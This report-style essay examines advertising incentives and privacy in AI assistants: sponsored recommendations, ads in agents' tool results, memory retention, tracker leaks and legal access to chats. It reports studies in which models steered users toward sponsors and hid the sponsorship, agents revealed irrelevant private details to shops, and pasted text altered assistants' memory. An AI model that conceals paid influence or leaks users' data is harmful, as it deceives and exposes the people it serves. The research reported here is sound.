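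The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the table may account for only a little of that effect. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well, and the researchers did not test a request for a table alone. The method also depends on users knowing what they want and the model having access to all the options. If the website withholds a cheaper flight from the model, the table won't include it.

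Maier and colleagues argue that such requests would not protect people from harmful products, because someone in financial distress cannot shop around. They did not test this. Requesting the total cost of every loan might well help Ruth, if she thought to do so and the table included the credit union.

A website's operator can also change the assistant's instructions, with mixed results. GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when its system prompt included an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after a similar instruction, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore has to test whether an instruction to put users first works.

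### Advertisements that agents read

An agent that shops for its user may see advertisements that the user never sees. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to the model. When one of these tools searches for products, its results can include paid listings.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) checked 101,363 public servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). When the researchers called the servers' tools, 226 servers returned advertisements. The practice is therefore rare so far, although the researchers also identified 173 advertising networks that target agents or chat apps. They could not examine servers that require a login. They also did not measure how often people use each server, and a few popular shopping tools could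 matter more than thousands of obscure ones.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and 65% of the links hid their destination. On average, the advertisements changed substantially when the researchers changed a question's topic or added an intention to buy, but the labelling did not adapt in the same way. Many of the listings were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission on sales, so the product might have appeared in the results even without the commission.

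A user sees a label in a tool's result only if the model repeats it, and Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often models do. In the flight test, models that mentioned a sponsored flight hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, so models may often leave out such labels too. The 65% figure is uncertain because Maier and colleagues found that different judging models often disagreed about whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues propose marking each paid item in a standard data field, so that the user's app could display the label whatever the model writes.

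Labels can also affect the model's choice. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to pick an item. But models can still choose a product more often with a labelled advertisement than with none. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the drug from 35% to 47.6%.

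### OpenAI's reply and how to check it

The main objection to applying these experiments to ChatGPT is that the researchers introduced the promotion themselves, by telling the models to favour sponsors or giving them advertisements to read. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that they are labelled and visually separated from the answer, and that they cannot appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. None of the studies contradicts this, because they show what a provider could do with a sentence in a system prompt rather than what OpenAI does.

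Independent evidence supports part of OpenAI's account. Researchers used 91 simulated accounts to study ChatGPT's advertising, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Pouryousef and colleagues report that this audit found ads below the answer, separate from the model's text. However, an ad's position does not show whether advertisers' payments affected the answer above it.

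OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising had not affected measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that answers are independent, because hidden promotion does not necessarily reduce trust. Tang's participants rated GPT-4o more highly when its answers included unlabelled advertisements, and few of the bookshop's customers noticed any bias.

A randomised comparison would be much better evidence. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could create matching accounts, turn off advertisements for a random half, ask them all the same shopping questions and count how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. They would need about 6,500 answers from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 22%.

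This comparison would be slow for outsiders, who would have to question the live chatbot because results from the version of a model that developers can access may not hold for the one the public uses (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). That study used at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening providers. At that rate, collecting 13,000 answers would take about 11 days of continuous querying. A platform's terms of service may also restrict automated questioning, even for research, according to the study. OpenAI could run the comparison on its own systems in far less time and let independent researchers check the data.

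Even a well-run comparison of accounts with and without advertisements could miss promotion that entered through training. If a provider rewarded its model for answers that led to sales, both groups would receive the same slanted advice. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check for this without access to the company's training data or methods. Researchers could look for indirect signs, such as a brand appearing in more answers after it starts advertising while similar brands that don't advertise appear about as often as before. Auditors with inside access could inspect the system prompts, the ranking software and the measures the company uses to reward its models.

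### American rules on deceptive advertising

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in the United States. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choice. Advertisers must also disclose clearly and conspicuously that something is an advertisement when people might not realise it.

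An assistant that recommended the partner lender without mentioning the $60 fee would seriously risk breaking this rule. Ruth could reasonably take the reply for disinterested advice, and knowing about the fee would probably affect how much she trusted it. Wu and colleagues cite a similar 2020 case in which the FTC accused the loan-comparison site LendEDU of presenting rankings as objective when they depended on payments from companies. They also note that the FTC objects to hidden fees and unfair price comparisons. An assistant could therefore break the law by withholding the partner's interest rate until after Ruth had applied, even if it never stated a false rate.

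A disclosure that people don't notice may not count as clear and conspicuous. The small link in Tang's experiment would be hard to defend, because about half of the participants missed it. Disclosure is even harder when an agent reads the advertisement, because the rules assume that the consumer sees the label. A tool's operator could attach a label that the model omits from its answer, leaving a dispute over whether the operator or the assistant's provider misled the user.

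The rules are weaker against promotion that is openly labelled and factually accurate. The persuasive chatbot with warnings and labels told shoppers that some books were sponsored, and most of its influence came from praise and faint criticism, which are hard to prove false. The FTC could instead argue that such persuasion is unfair, but picking one $7 novel over another hardly causes a shopper the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires.

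## What assistants record, remember and infer about users

The models in the flight test treated a neurosurgeon and a warehouse worker differently because the researchers had put their jobs in the prompt. A commercial assistant can learn such facts from its users' messages. Recording messages is an intrusion when the information reaches people, or serves purposes, that the user had no reason to expect, but not by itself, because an assistant has to receive a question to answer it.

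### When recording becomes intrusive

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where it occurs. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as considering who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether a racing heart at night could be a panic attack. She is both the sender and the subject of this information about her mental health, and the provider is the recipient. She sends it on the understanding that the provider will use it to answer her. If a contractor reads the message, the recipient has changed, and if the provider uses it six months later to sell her a loan, the terms have changed. If she asks about her brother's panic attacks instead, the subject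 is someone who has not agreed to any terms.

Other theories handle this case less well. If privacy means secrecy, Ruth gave hers up when she pressed "send", just as patients would by talking to a doctor. If privacy means control over information, she keeps it as long as she decides who receives the information. This explains why people value deletion buttons and opt-outs, but it also implies that she has no complaint once she has accepted a privacy policy she never read. It also offers little protection to her brother, who has no control over her account.

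Contextual integrity is weaker when applied to AI assistants because it relies on norms that are still unsettled. People broadly know what a doctor may do with a list of symptoms, but some users treat an assistant like a search engine and others like a therapist. If norms are only what people have come to expect, a provider could make almost any practice acceptable by continuing it for long enough. The theory is still a good way to identify what has changed in a flow of information, even when people disagree about whether the change is acceptable.

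### From the log to the training data

Providers normally log each prompt and reply, but they don't have to. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes an option for some business customers under which the company never stores their prompts or the replies.

Consumers get different terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers. The table shows the rules as of May 2025, plus a change Anthropic made that September.

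| Provider and assistant | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Lets users opt out | How long it keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 or 36 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | No clear route | Indefinitely |
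| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | For a limited period |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the user deletes them |

The entry for Amazon relies on a notice inside the Nova chatbot because the company's written policies did not mention AI training. Google's entry is unclear because King and colleagues list an opt-out in their table but say in the text that they found no clear way to opt out. All six companies appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

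Privacy policies show what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. They also change often. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page that tracks the document, has captured 20 versions, the latest from September 2026. OpenAI's users can still opt out of having their data used for training.

Staff or contractors read some conversations to judge the quality of replies. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, then keeps them for three years by default. Disconnecting a chat offers limited protection if the text identifies the user. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

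Providers also look for dangerous or illegal use. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of users involved is smaller, because OpenAI may send several reports about one person. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* states that these reports can include information about the user and that the clearing house passes them to the police.

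A chat used for training can affect a model long after the provider deletes the text. Microsoft said it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data before training, and was the only one of the six companies to describe removing such details from chats. OpenAI promises more vaguely, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, to reduce the amount of personal information in training data. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only for teenagers who opted in. OpenAI and others exclude business customers' chats by default, so employees may get stronger protection at work than at home.

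Users can ask OpenAI to delete their data. The company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 98% of them, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons.

### Memory that users cannot see

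In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether the memories that assistants show their users are complete. In June and July 2026 they opened accounts for two invented people, whose personal details covered 83 attributes, from age to medical history. They chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess. They then worked the details into ordinary requests without asking the assistants to remember anything.

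Next, the researchers deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. They read the list of memories that each assistant showed the user, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each detail separately. They counted a detail as stored if any of these checks revealed it. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details on the visible list | Answers that revealed a detail after full deletion |
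|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 18% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 15% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 2% |

On average, asking about details one by one revealed 21 percentage points more of them than the visible lists did. A user who found nothing about their health on the list could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant held no such information.

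Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden saved memory, but deleted chats that OpenAI had not yet purged may explain much of it. ChatGPT gave the right detail in 35% of its answers to specific questions when the researchers had deleted only the chats, and in 27% when they had also deleted the saved memory. Erasing the saved memory made so little difference that ChatGPT was probably still drawing on the deleted chats. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to purge them, so the test does not show that it broke its own rule. Repeating the test after 31 days would check whether it does. But a user who deletes a conversation about self-harm would probably not expect the assistant to draw on it two days later.

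Pasted text can also end up in memory. In another test, the researchers pasted passages containing words such as "remember" and then asked for help with an unrelated task. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's rose from 31% to 47%. Claude had stored no identifiers in the ordinary chats, but in this test it stored email addresses and phone numbers. Someone who pastes an email from a friend to get a summary could therefore add the friend's details to their assistant's memory.

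### Assistants that read pages, inboxes and rooms

Users choose what to type in a chat window, but an assistant that reads a screen or web page receives everything on it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes browsers in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. These browsers keep a history of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded at each step. If the agent opens a bank statement to find one payment, the history may include the whole statement. An assistant in a wearable microphone can also record people who have no account with the provider and no settings to change.

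In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They routed the browser's traffic through a program that decrypted and logged it, then visited 20 websites with each assistant. Ten of the sites required a login, including a university health portal and the American tax authority's website. On every site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

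Nine of the ten assistants sent requests through their own company's servers. Several transmitted the full text of private pages and could answer questions about a patient's medical history. Merlin also collected what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax site. Harpa collected health records and private messages, although its Chrome extension store page said it did not collect user data. Some assistants also sent information to outside trackers.

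HIPAA, the American health privacy law, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. A patient had installed these extensions, so Vekaria and colleagues' claim that collecting health records clearly violated HIPAA is doubtful. Harpa's broken promise looks more like a deceptive practice under consumer law.

The audit also found less intrusive designs. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to the company's server, which fetched the page itself, so the server could not read anything behind a login. The Wiseone extension asked for permission on each new site. None of the ten extensions monitored scrolling or clicks while the user was not using the assistant, though two responded automatically to web searches.

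To test for profiling, the researchers posed as a rich young man from southern California who liked horses. Four assistants correctly answered questions about his location, age, gender, wealth and interests after the researchers revealed these facts in searches or chat, and still did so in a new tab. But when the researchers only browsed pages that hinted at the same facts, those four did no better than they had with no information. The audit is therefore good evidence that the assistants transmitted private pages, but weak evidence that they used those pages to build profiles.

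Assistants can also reveal information to the websites they visit. In an example from Roh and colleagues, a user with diabetes asks an agent to buy glucose test strips and gives it access to emails that mention a divorce. The shop needs to know about the test strips but not the divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by searching for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" or clicking a filter for divorced customers.

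Roh and colleagues ran agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, using three older OpenAI models, and had another model check whether the agents revealed irrelevant facts about the user. Agents did so roughly five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through what they typed, so software that checked only the text would have missed most of the disclosures. The researchers filled the prompts with private facts, so these results don't show how often agents overshare in everyday use. Removing the irrelevant facts from the prompts improved the agents' success at their tasks by up to 17.9%.

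Memory makes this kind of disclosure more serious. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails in response to prompts designed to draw out stored details. Gemini revealed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and immigration status, even though nobody had mentioned them in the current conversation. The other four assistants did not send emails on their own, so the test cannot show whether Gemini is more likely than the others to disclose stored details.

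### How a model infers what nobody told it

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a message that reveals its writer's city and approximate age without stating either. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, and the price of karak. The Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, and karak is a spiced tea popular in the Gulf. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. Someone who was 12 to 17 then would be 28 to 33 in 2026.

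A model can infer income and illness in the same way. A question about whether a final pay packet will cover the rent suggests the user has little money. Questions about constant thirst and blurred vision, asked weeks apart, might suggest diabetes. Memory increases the risk because it lets an assistant combine clues from separate conversations.

Vekaria and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer private traits from people's posts on sites such as Reddit. The model's first guess was right 85% of the time.

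Later models have worked from even less direct evidence. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether models could profile people from the advertisements they had seen. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 41% of them in the right age bracket, about twice as many as it would have by always guessing the most common bracket. Its estimates were off by less than one bracket on average. In tests on single browsing sessions, it also estimated age more accurately than human judges did. Both people and models had trouble estimating income. According to *Position* (2025), people uploaded photos of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT in April 2025, and its o3 and o4-mini models often worked out where the photos were taken.

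These tests may understate what a provider could infer, because none of them used private chats, in which people explain their problems at length. But even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags when a trait is rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users have a certain illness, and that a model flags 85% of them but also 15% of everyone else. It would flag 17 people who have the illness and 147 who do not, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Those 147 people could receive worse advice or offers because of a condition they don't have, and would find it hard to correct a record they cannot see.

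Researchers can reduce such errors by telling a model not to guess. *GraphProfiler* (2026), for example, instructs its model to answer "Unknown" when the text doesn't support a conclusion. A company that wants a profile of every user has less reason to be so cautious.

Users cannot easily protect themselves by leaving out their names. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing names and cities from messages are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a distinctive landmark. People can therefore still be identified from their conversations after a provider has removed their names, which matters when courts demand the records.

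### Access by courts and police

In 2025, a copyright lawsuit temporarily forced OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company and wanted records of its model's output as evidence. On 13 May, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang had refused a similar request in January, but OpenAI had since failed to say whether it would set deleted chats aside voluntarily.

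OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, reasoning that some users might want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not the enterprise or education versions.

The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

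The publishers also won access to conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. In January 2026, Stein upheld orders to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. This was at most about 0.2% of the tens of billions that OpenAI had. The company had offered to search for relevant conversations instead, but the court rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Users' conversations were now going to a new recipient for a new purpose, and removing names may not have removed every clue to users' identities.

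Governments make far fewer demands, but the number is growing quickly. OpenAI distinguishes requests for the content of conversations from requests for other account data.

| Period | Requests for other account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Government requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, 62 of 75 requests led to disclosure, affecting 84 accounts, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. These numbers are tiny for a service with more than a billion users, but a single account may contain years of intimate conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a valid legal order for disclosure, or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of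 death or serious injury. The table excludes demands from opponents in civil lawsuits.

Chats have begun to appear as evidence. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 American cases in two years. A ruling of 3 December 2026 may make such evidence easier to obtain. It concerned the ChatGPT logs of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which wanted to keep the logs sealed.

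The judge ordered the release of most of the conversations, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Another company might succeed in showing that the act applies to its chatbot, but if courts decide that it does not cover chatbots, conversations with assistants will have less legal protection than emails.

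### Replika and European data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. Italy's data protection authority applied this rule to Replika. In February 2023 it ordered the app to suspend service in Italy, citing risks to children, and in April 2025 it fined the provider, Luka, €5 million.

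datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports the regulator's findings that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing data through Replika, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said that minors could not use the app, but it had no system for checking ages, and the one it later introduced still had flaws. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* adds that Luka also lacked a legal basis for developing Replika's language model.

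The regulator did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone or caused a financial loss. This makes data protection law easier to apply than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. But the GDPR doesn't prohibit intimate chatbots, so a companion app with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy policy and effective age checks could still collect an adult's most private thoughts. The fine also came more than two years after the suspension, a long time for users whose data Luka already held.

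### Which uses need to identify the user

Recording is useful because many users want assistants with memory, providers need records to detect abuse, and real conversations reveal failures that artificial tests miss. But these purposes do not all require the same data.

Memory has to be linked to an account, but it doesn't have to be linked to a legal name or available to everyone the assistant deals with. *Puda* (2026) describes a system that converts a person's browsing records into versions with different levels of detail, and gives outside services only the level the user has authorised. A travel site could learn that a user prefers cheap hotels without seeing the pages that revealed it.

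Abuse detection is the strongest reason to identify users. A provider can't spot someone who spreads a dangerous project over several chats unless it can link those chats, and a report to the police is of little use if it doesn't help identify the person. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 times as many child-safety reports as it received government requests for data.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows both the value and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI found and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, but did not alert the police, for which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. She then opened a second account. Better identification might have caught that account, but recording more conversations would not have corrected the decision not to alert the police about the first.

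Model improvement is the weakest reason to hold identifiable data. Developers need to know that an answer failed, but seldom who received it. For some purposes, they don't need to read the text. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, for example, relied on a model's ratings and on summaries of similar chats. Training requires the text, and the difficulty of removing every clue to a user's identity is a reason to ask users for permission first and to keep their chats for less time.

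Anthropic keeps the chats of Claude users who opt out of training for only 30 days, but keeps everyone else's for five years. Claude can evidently serve the users who opt out, so answering questions does not require the longer period. If a user never changes the setting, a question about panic attacks could stay on the company's servers almost five years longer than if they had opted out.

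## How conversations reach outside tracking companies

The trackers on many assistants' web pages send information straight from the user's browser to companies such as Google and Meta, which need no access to the provider's servers. Users see no sign of this. Even if the provider deletes chats on schedule, these companies may have learned about a chat while the user was typing.

### From a page title to a named person

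Tracking pixels are a common kind of tracker, named after the invisible one-pixel images that did the same job on older sites. Website owners install them to see which advertisements bring in customers and which pages people visit. When someone opens a page or clicks a button, the pixel can send the page's address and title to the advertising or analytics company that wrote it. It usually also sends the code from a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognise the same browser later.

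On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". On a chatbot's website, the provider's software often generates the title from the user's prompt, so that people can find their old chats. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, a conference paper released in October 2026, explain how this exposes conversations. In Ruth's case, it would work like this:

1. Ruth opens the assistant's website, and her browser loads the tracker's code along with the page.
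2. She creates an account. The code copies her email address from the sign-up form and sends it to the tracking company.
3. She asks about the loan. The assistant replies, and the provider's software titles the page "Borrowing $2,000 after job loss".
4. She opens an older chat and then returns to this one. The code treats her return as an ordinary page view, so it reads the title and sends it off with the same cookie.
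5. The company matches the cookies and can now connect her email address to a summary of her problem.

Many sites hash the email address first, converting it into a string of characters that can't easily be turned back into the address. This offers little protection, because the same address always produces the same string. If the tracking company already has Ruth's address, it can hash its own copy and look for a match.

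Session replay software records what appears on a page and what the user does there, so that the site's staff can watch the visit like a video. On a chatbot's page, the recording can include the whole conversation, not just its title. Bekos and colleagues found that Microsoft's replay tool, Clarity, captured the prompt on two services before the chat had a title. Another service, You.com, put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that read the address received it.

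### Three audits

In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested the websites of 42 services, of which 25 were general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They created accounts, asked a question, asked another in a new chat, and switched between the two chats. They asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather and about finding a dentist. They asked health services a question that mentioned anxiety and medication, and legal services one about immigration status. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts and titles.

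They report that 21 services sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent full prompts. Both totals appear to count the education service iAsk twice, once for its ordinary version and once for its mental health companion, although the total of 42 counts it only once. The companion was the only health service that leaked a conversation, and it sent the user's email address unhashed. The legal service AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and a hashed or plain email address in the same request to both Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

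Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked titles or prompts, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight of those 11 cases, one company received both and could connect them. The researchers saw the connection directly in six, either in a single request or through a shared identifier. In the other two, the company would have had to match the user's internet address or browser characteristics. For the remaining three chatbots, including ChatGPT, the email address and the conversation went to different companies.

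To find out which actions caused the leaks, the team repeated the test on nine of the 13 with a modified browser that logged what each script read and sent. Six services leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did when the user went back to an earlier chat. On Writesonic, even deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular chatbots in April with one prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen of them contacted at least one outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent Clarity the prompt and readable parts of the reply.

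*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) covers nine leading services, tested from Spain. Most of the team works at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. Unlike the two American teams, they also tested Android apps and varied the users' cookie choices.

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
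| Services | 20 websites | 42 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
| Test | One health question | Two questions, with switching between chats | Health questions, with different cookie, account and sharing settings |
| What counted as exposed content | Chat addresses and identifiers, titles, prompts and replies | Complete titles or prompts | Chat addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots |
| Main result | 15 shared chat addresses or identifiers, and 3 shared readable conversation text | 21 shared titles, and 9 shared prompts | 6 websites and 3 apps shared conversation data |

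### Why the counts differ

The studies mostly counted different things, and a page can have a tracker without leaking a conversation. The counts of 17 of 20 in April and 21 of 42 in May therefore do not show that tracking declined. In the April test, for example, the chatbot Poe shared a chat's address but not its title, which was enough for Jazlan and colleagues to count it but not for Bekos and colleagues.

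The teams also disagreed about what makes a company a third party. Gemini sends data to Google Analytics, but Google owns both, so Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini contacted no outside companies. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Oliveira and colleagues did count such services as third parties. This helps explain why they found tracking on all nine services. Both approaches are reasonable from Ruth's point of view. No new company learns about her loan if Gemini sends that information to Google Analytics, but Google may still use it for a purpose she didn't expect.

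The results also depended on what the researchers did on each site. In the modified browser, three of the nine chatbots leaked nothing until the user returned to an earlier chat, which the April test did not include. The samples also differed, because Bekos and colleagues included many small specialist services.

### Cookie banners and private chats

Rejecting optional cookies reduces tracking on some services. LeakyLM, a disclosure about four assistants that the IMDEA team published in May, reported that rejecting them stopped Claude from loading Meta's pixel and from forwarding data to 11 advertising and marketing platforms. But Intercom, which supplies the customer-support widget on Claude's website, still received the user's email address and the URLs of their chats. ChatGPT sent chat titles to Google Analytics for logged-in users on the free plan regardless of their cookie choice, and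 Grok did so for all users.

Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers on four of the nine services in the later study kept collecting data after the user clicked "reject". The researchers also found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. Rijo reports that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after a rejection. This figure probably represents 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services on the websites, and those 26 include OneTrust, which displays cookie banners and so has to load even for people who refuse. The percentage also doesn't measure how much conversation data the services received.

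Ad blockers can stop a browser from contacting Meta, but they can't stop a provider's server from doing so. LeakyLM describes how, after the third message in a chat, Grok's website sent the chat's address and title to a server that passed them on to Meta and TikTok. This happened only if the user had accepted cookies, so rejecting them would have protected users better than an ad blocker.

Many assistants offer private chats, a temporary mode that leaves no history. In the most encouraging result, Jazlan and colleagues found that no private chat exposed the user's identity or any content to an outside company. Connections between chatbots and outside domains fell from 178 to 13, but that comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 178 connections came from all 20 chatbots, and only some of them offer private chats. Jazlan and colleagues list seven in the paper but give the number as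 ten on the study's website. They also started recording only after they had opened the private chat, so they would have missed anything the site sent beforehand.

LeakyLM, by contrast, reports that private mode made no difference on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, all of which Jazlan and colleagues tested in that mode. The two teams may have tested different settings or recorded different parts of the visit. The paper does not list a private mode for any of the three chatbots that sent readable conversations to Clarity, so the users who most needed that option did not have it.

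### What happened to the data afterwards

All three studies recorded data leaving the browser or app, but none could observe what the tracking companies did with it. A company might discard a title, count it in a website's traffic statistics, or add it to an advertising profile. Researchers could investigate this by discussing different illnesses from otherwise identical accounts and comparing the advertisements shown to each account on other sites.

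In some cases, it is uncertain whether trackers could even access the conversations. In *LeakyLM*, a sceptical blog post named after the disclosure, ndurner points out that a chat's address is only useful to a tracker that can open it. ChatGPT and Claude normally show a chat only to its owner, so ndurner thinks only Grok and some versions of Perplexity may have given trackers access to conversations. This is a fair criticism of the claim that all four assistants were leaking conversations, but a chat's title alone can reveal a diagnosis or a debt.

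Grok's chats were readable by default to anyone with the link. When the IMDEA team put test links in conversations, visitors from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries opened the test links over the next hours and days, according to Cornelißen. Something had evidently read the text, but the addresses do not show whether it was a tracker, a search engine or xAI's own software. When users deliberately shared a Grok chat, TikTok's tracker could collect the wording of messages and the address of a screenshot.

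Much less is known about mobile apps. Three of the eight Android apps passed conversation data to outside companies, and none of the teams tested iPhones. Some apps also sent other information. Claude's Android app, for instance, sent the phone's location and device ID to Sift Science, a fraud-detection company. This may have a legitimate security purpose, but many users would not expect it.

It is also unclear what the providers knew. Bekos and colleagues call much of the capture inadvertent, because the trackers read titles on chatbots exactly as they do on any other website. This is persuasive evidence of how the code works, but not of what a provider's staff had noticed. Two configurations suggest that some providers had at least thought about what to send. Someone at or working for xAI had set up a report to be sent when a user wrote a third message, perhaps just to measure how many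 people kept chatting. Anthropic had blocked chat titles from the data it shared for advertising but allowed email addresses, so it had apparently recognised that titles were sensitive.

### Lawsuits and regulators

In three lawsuits against two of the providers, users allege that trackers passed on information from conversations. *Doe v. Perplexity AI*, filed on 31 March 2026, also names Meta and Google as defendants. *Lim v. OpenAI* and *Couture v. OpenAI*, both filed in May, concern ChatGPT. *Lim* relies on the federal wiretap law, California's Invasion of Privacy Act and state common law, according to ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

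Perplexity removed Meta's pixel three days after being sued. LeakyLM suggests that the suit may have been the reason, but Perplexity could have had other reasons. In July, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss Couture's case, arguing that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

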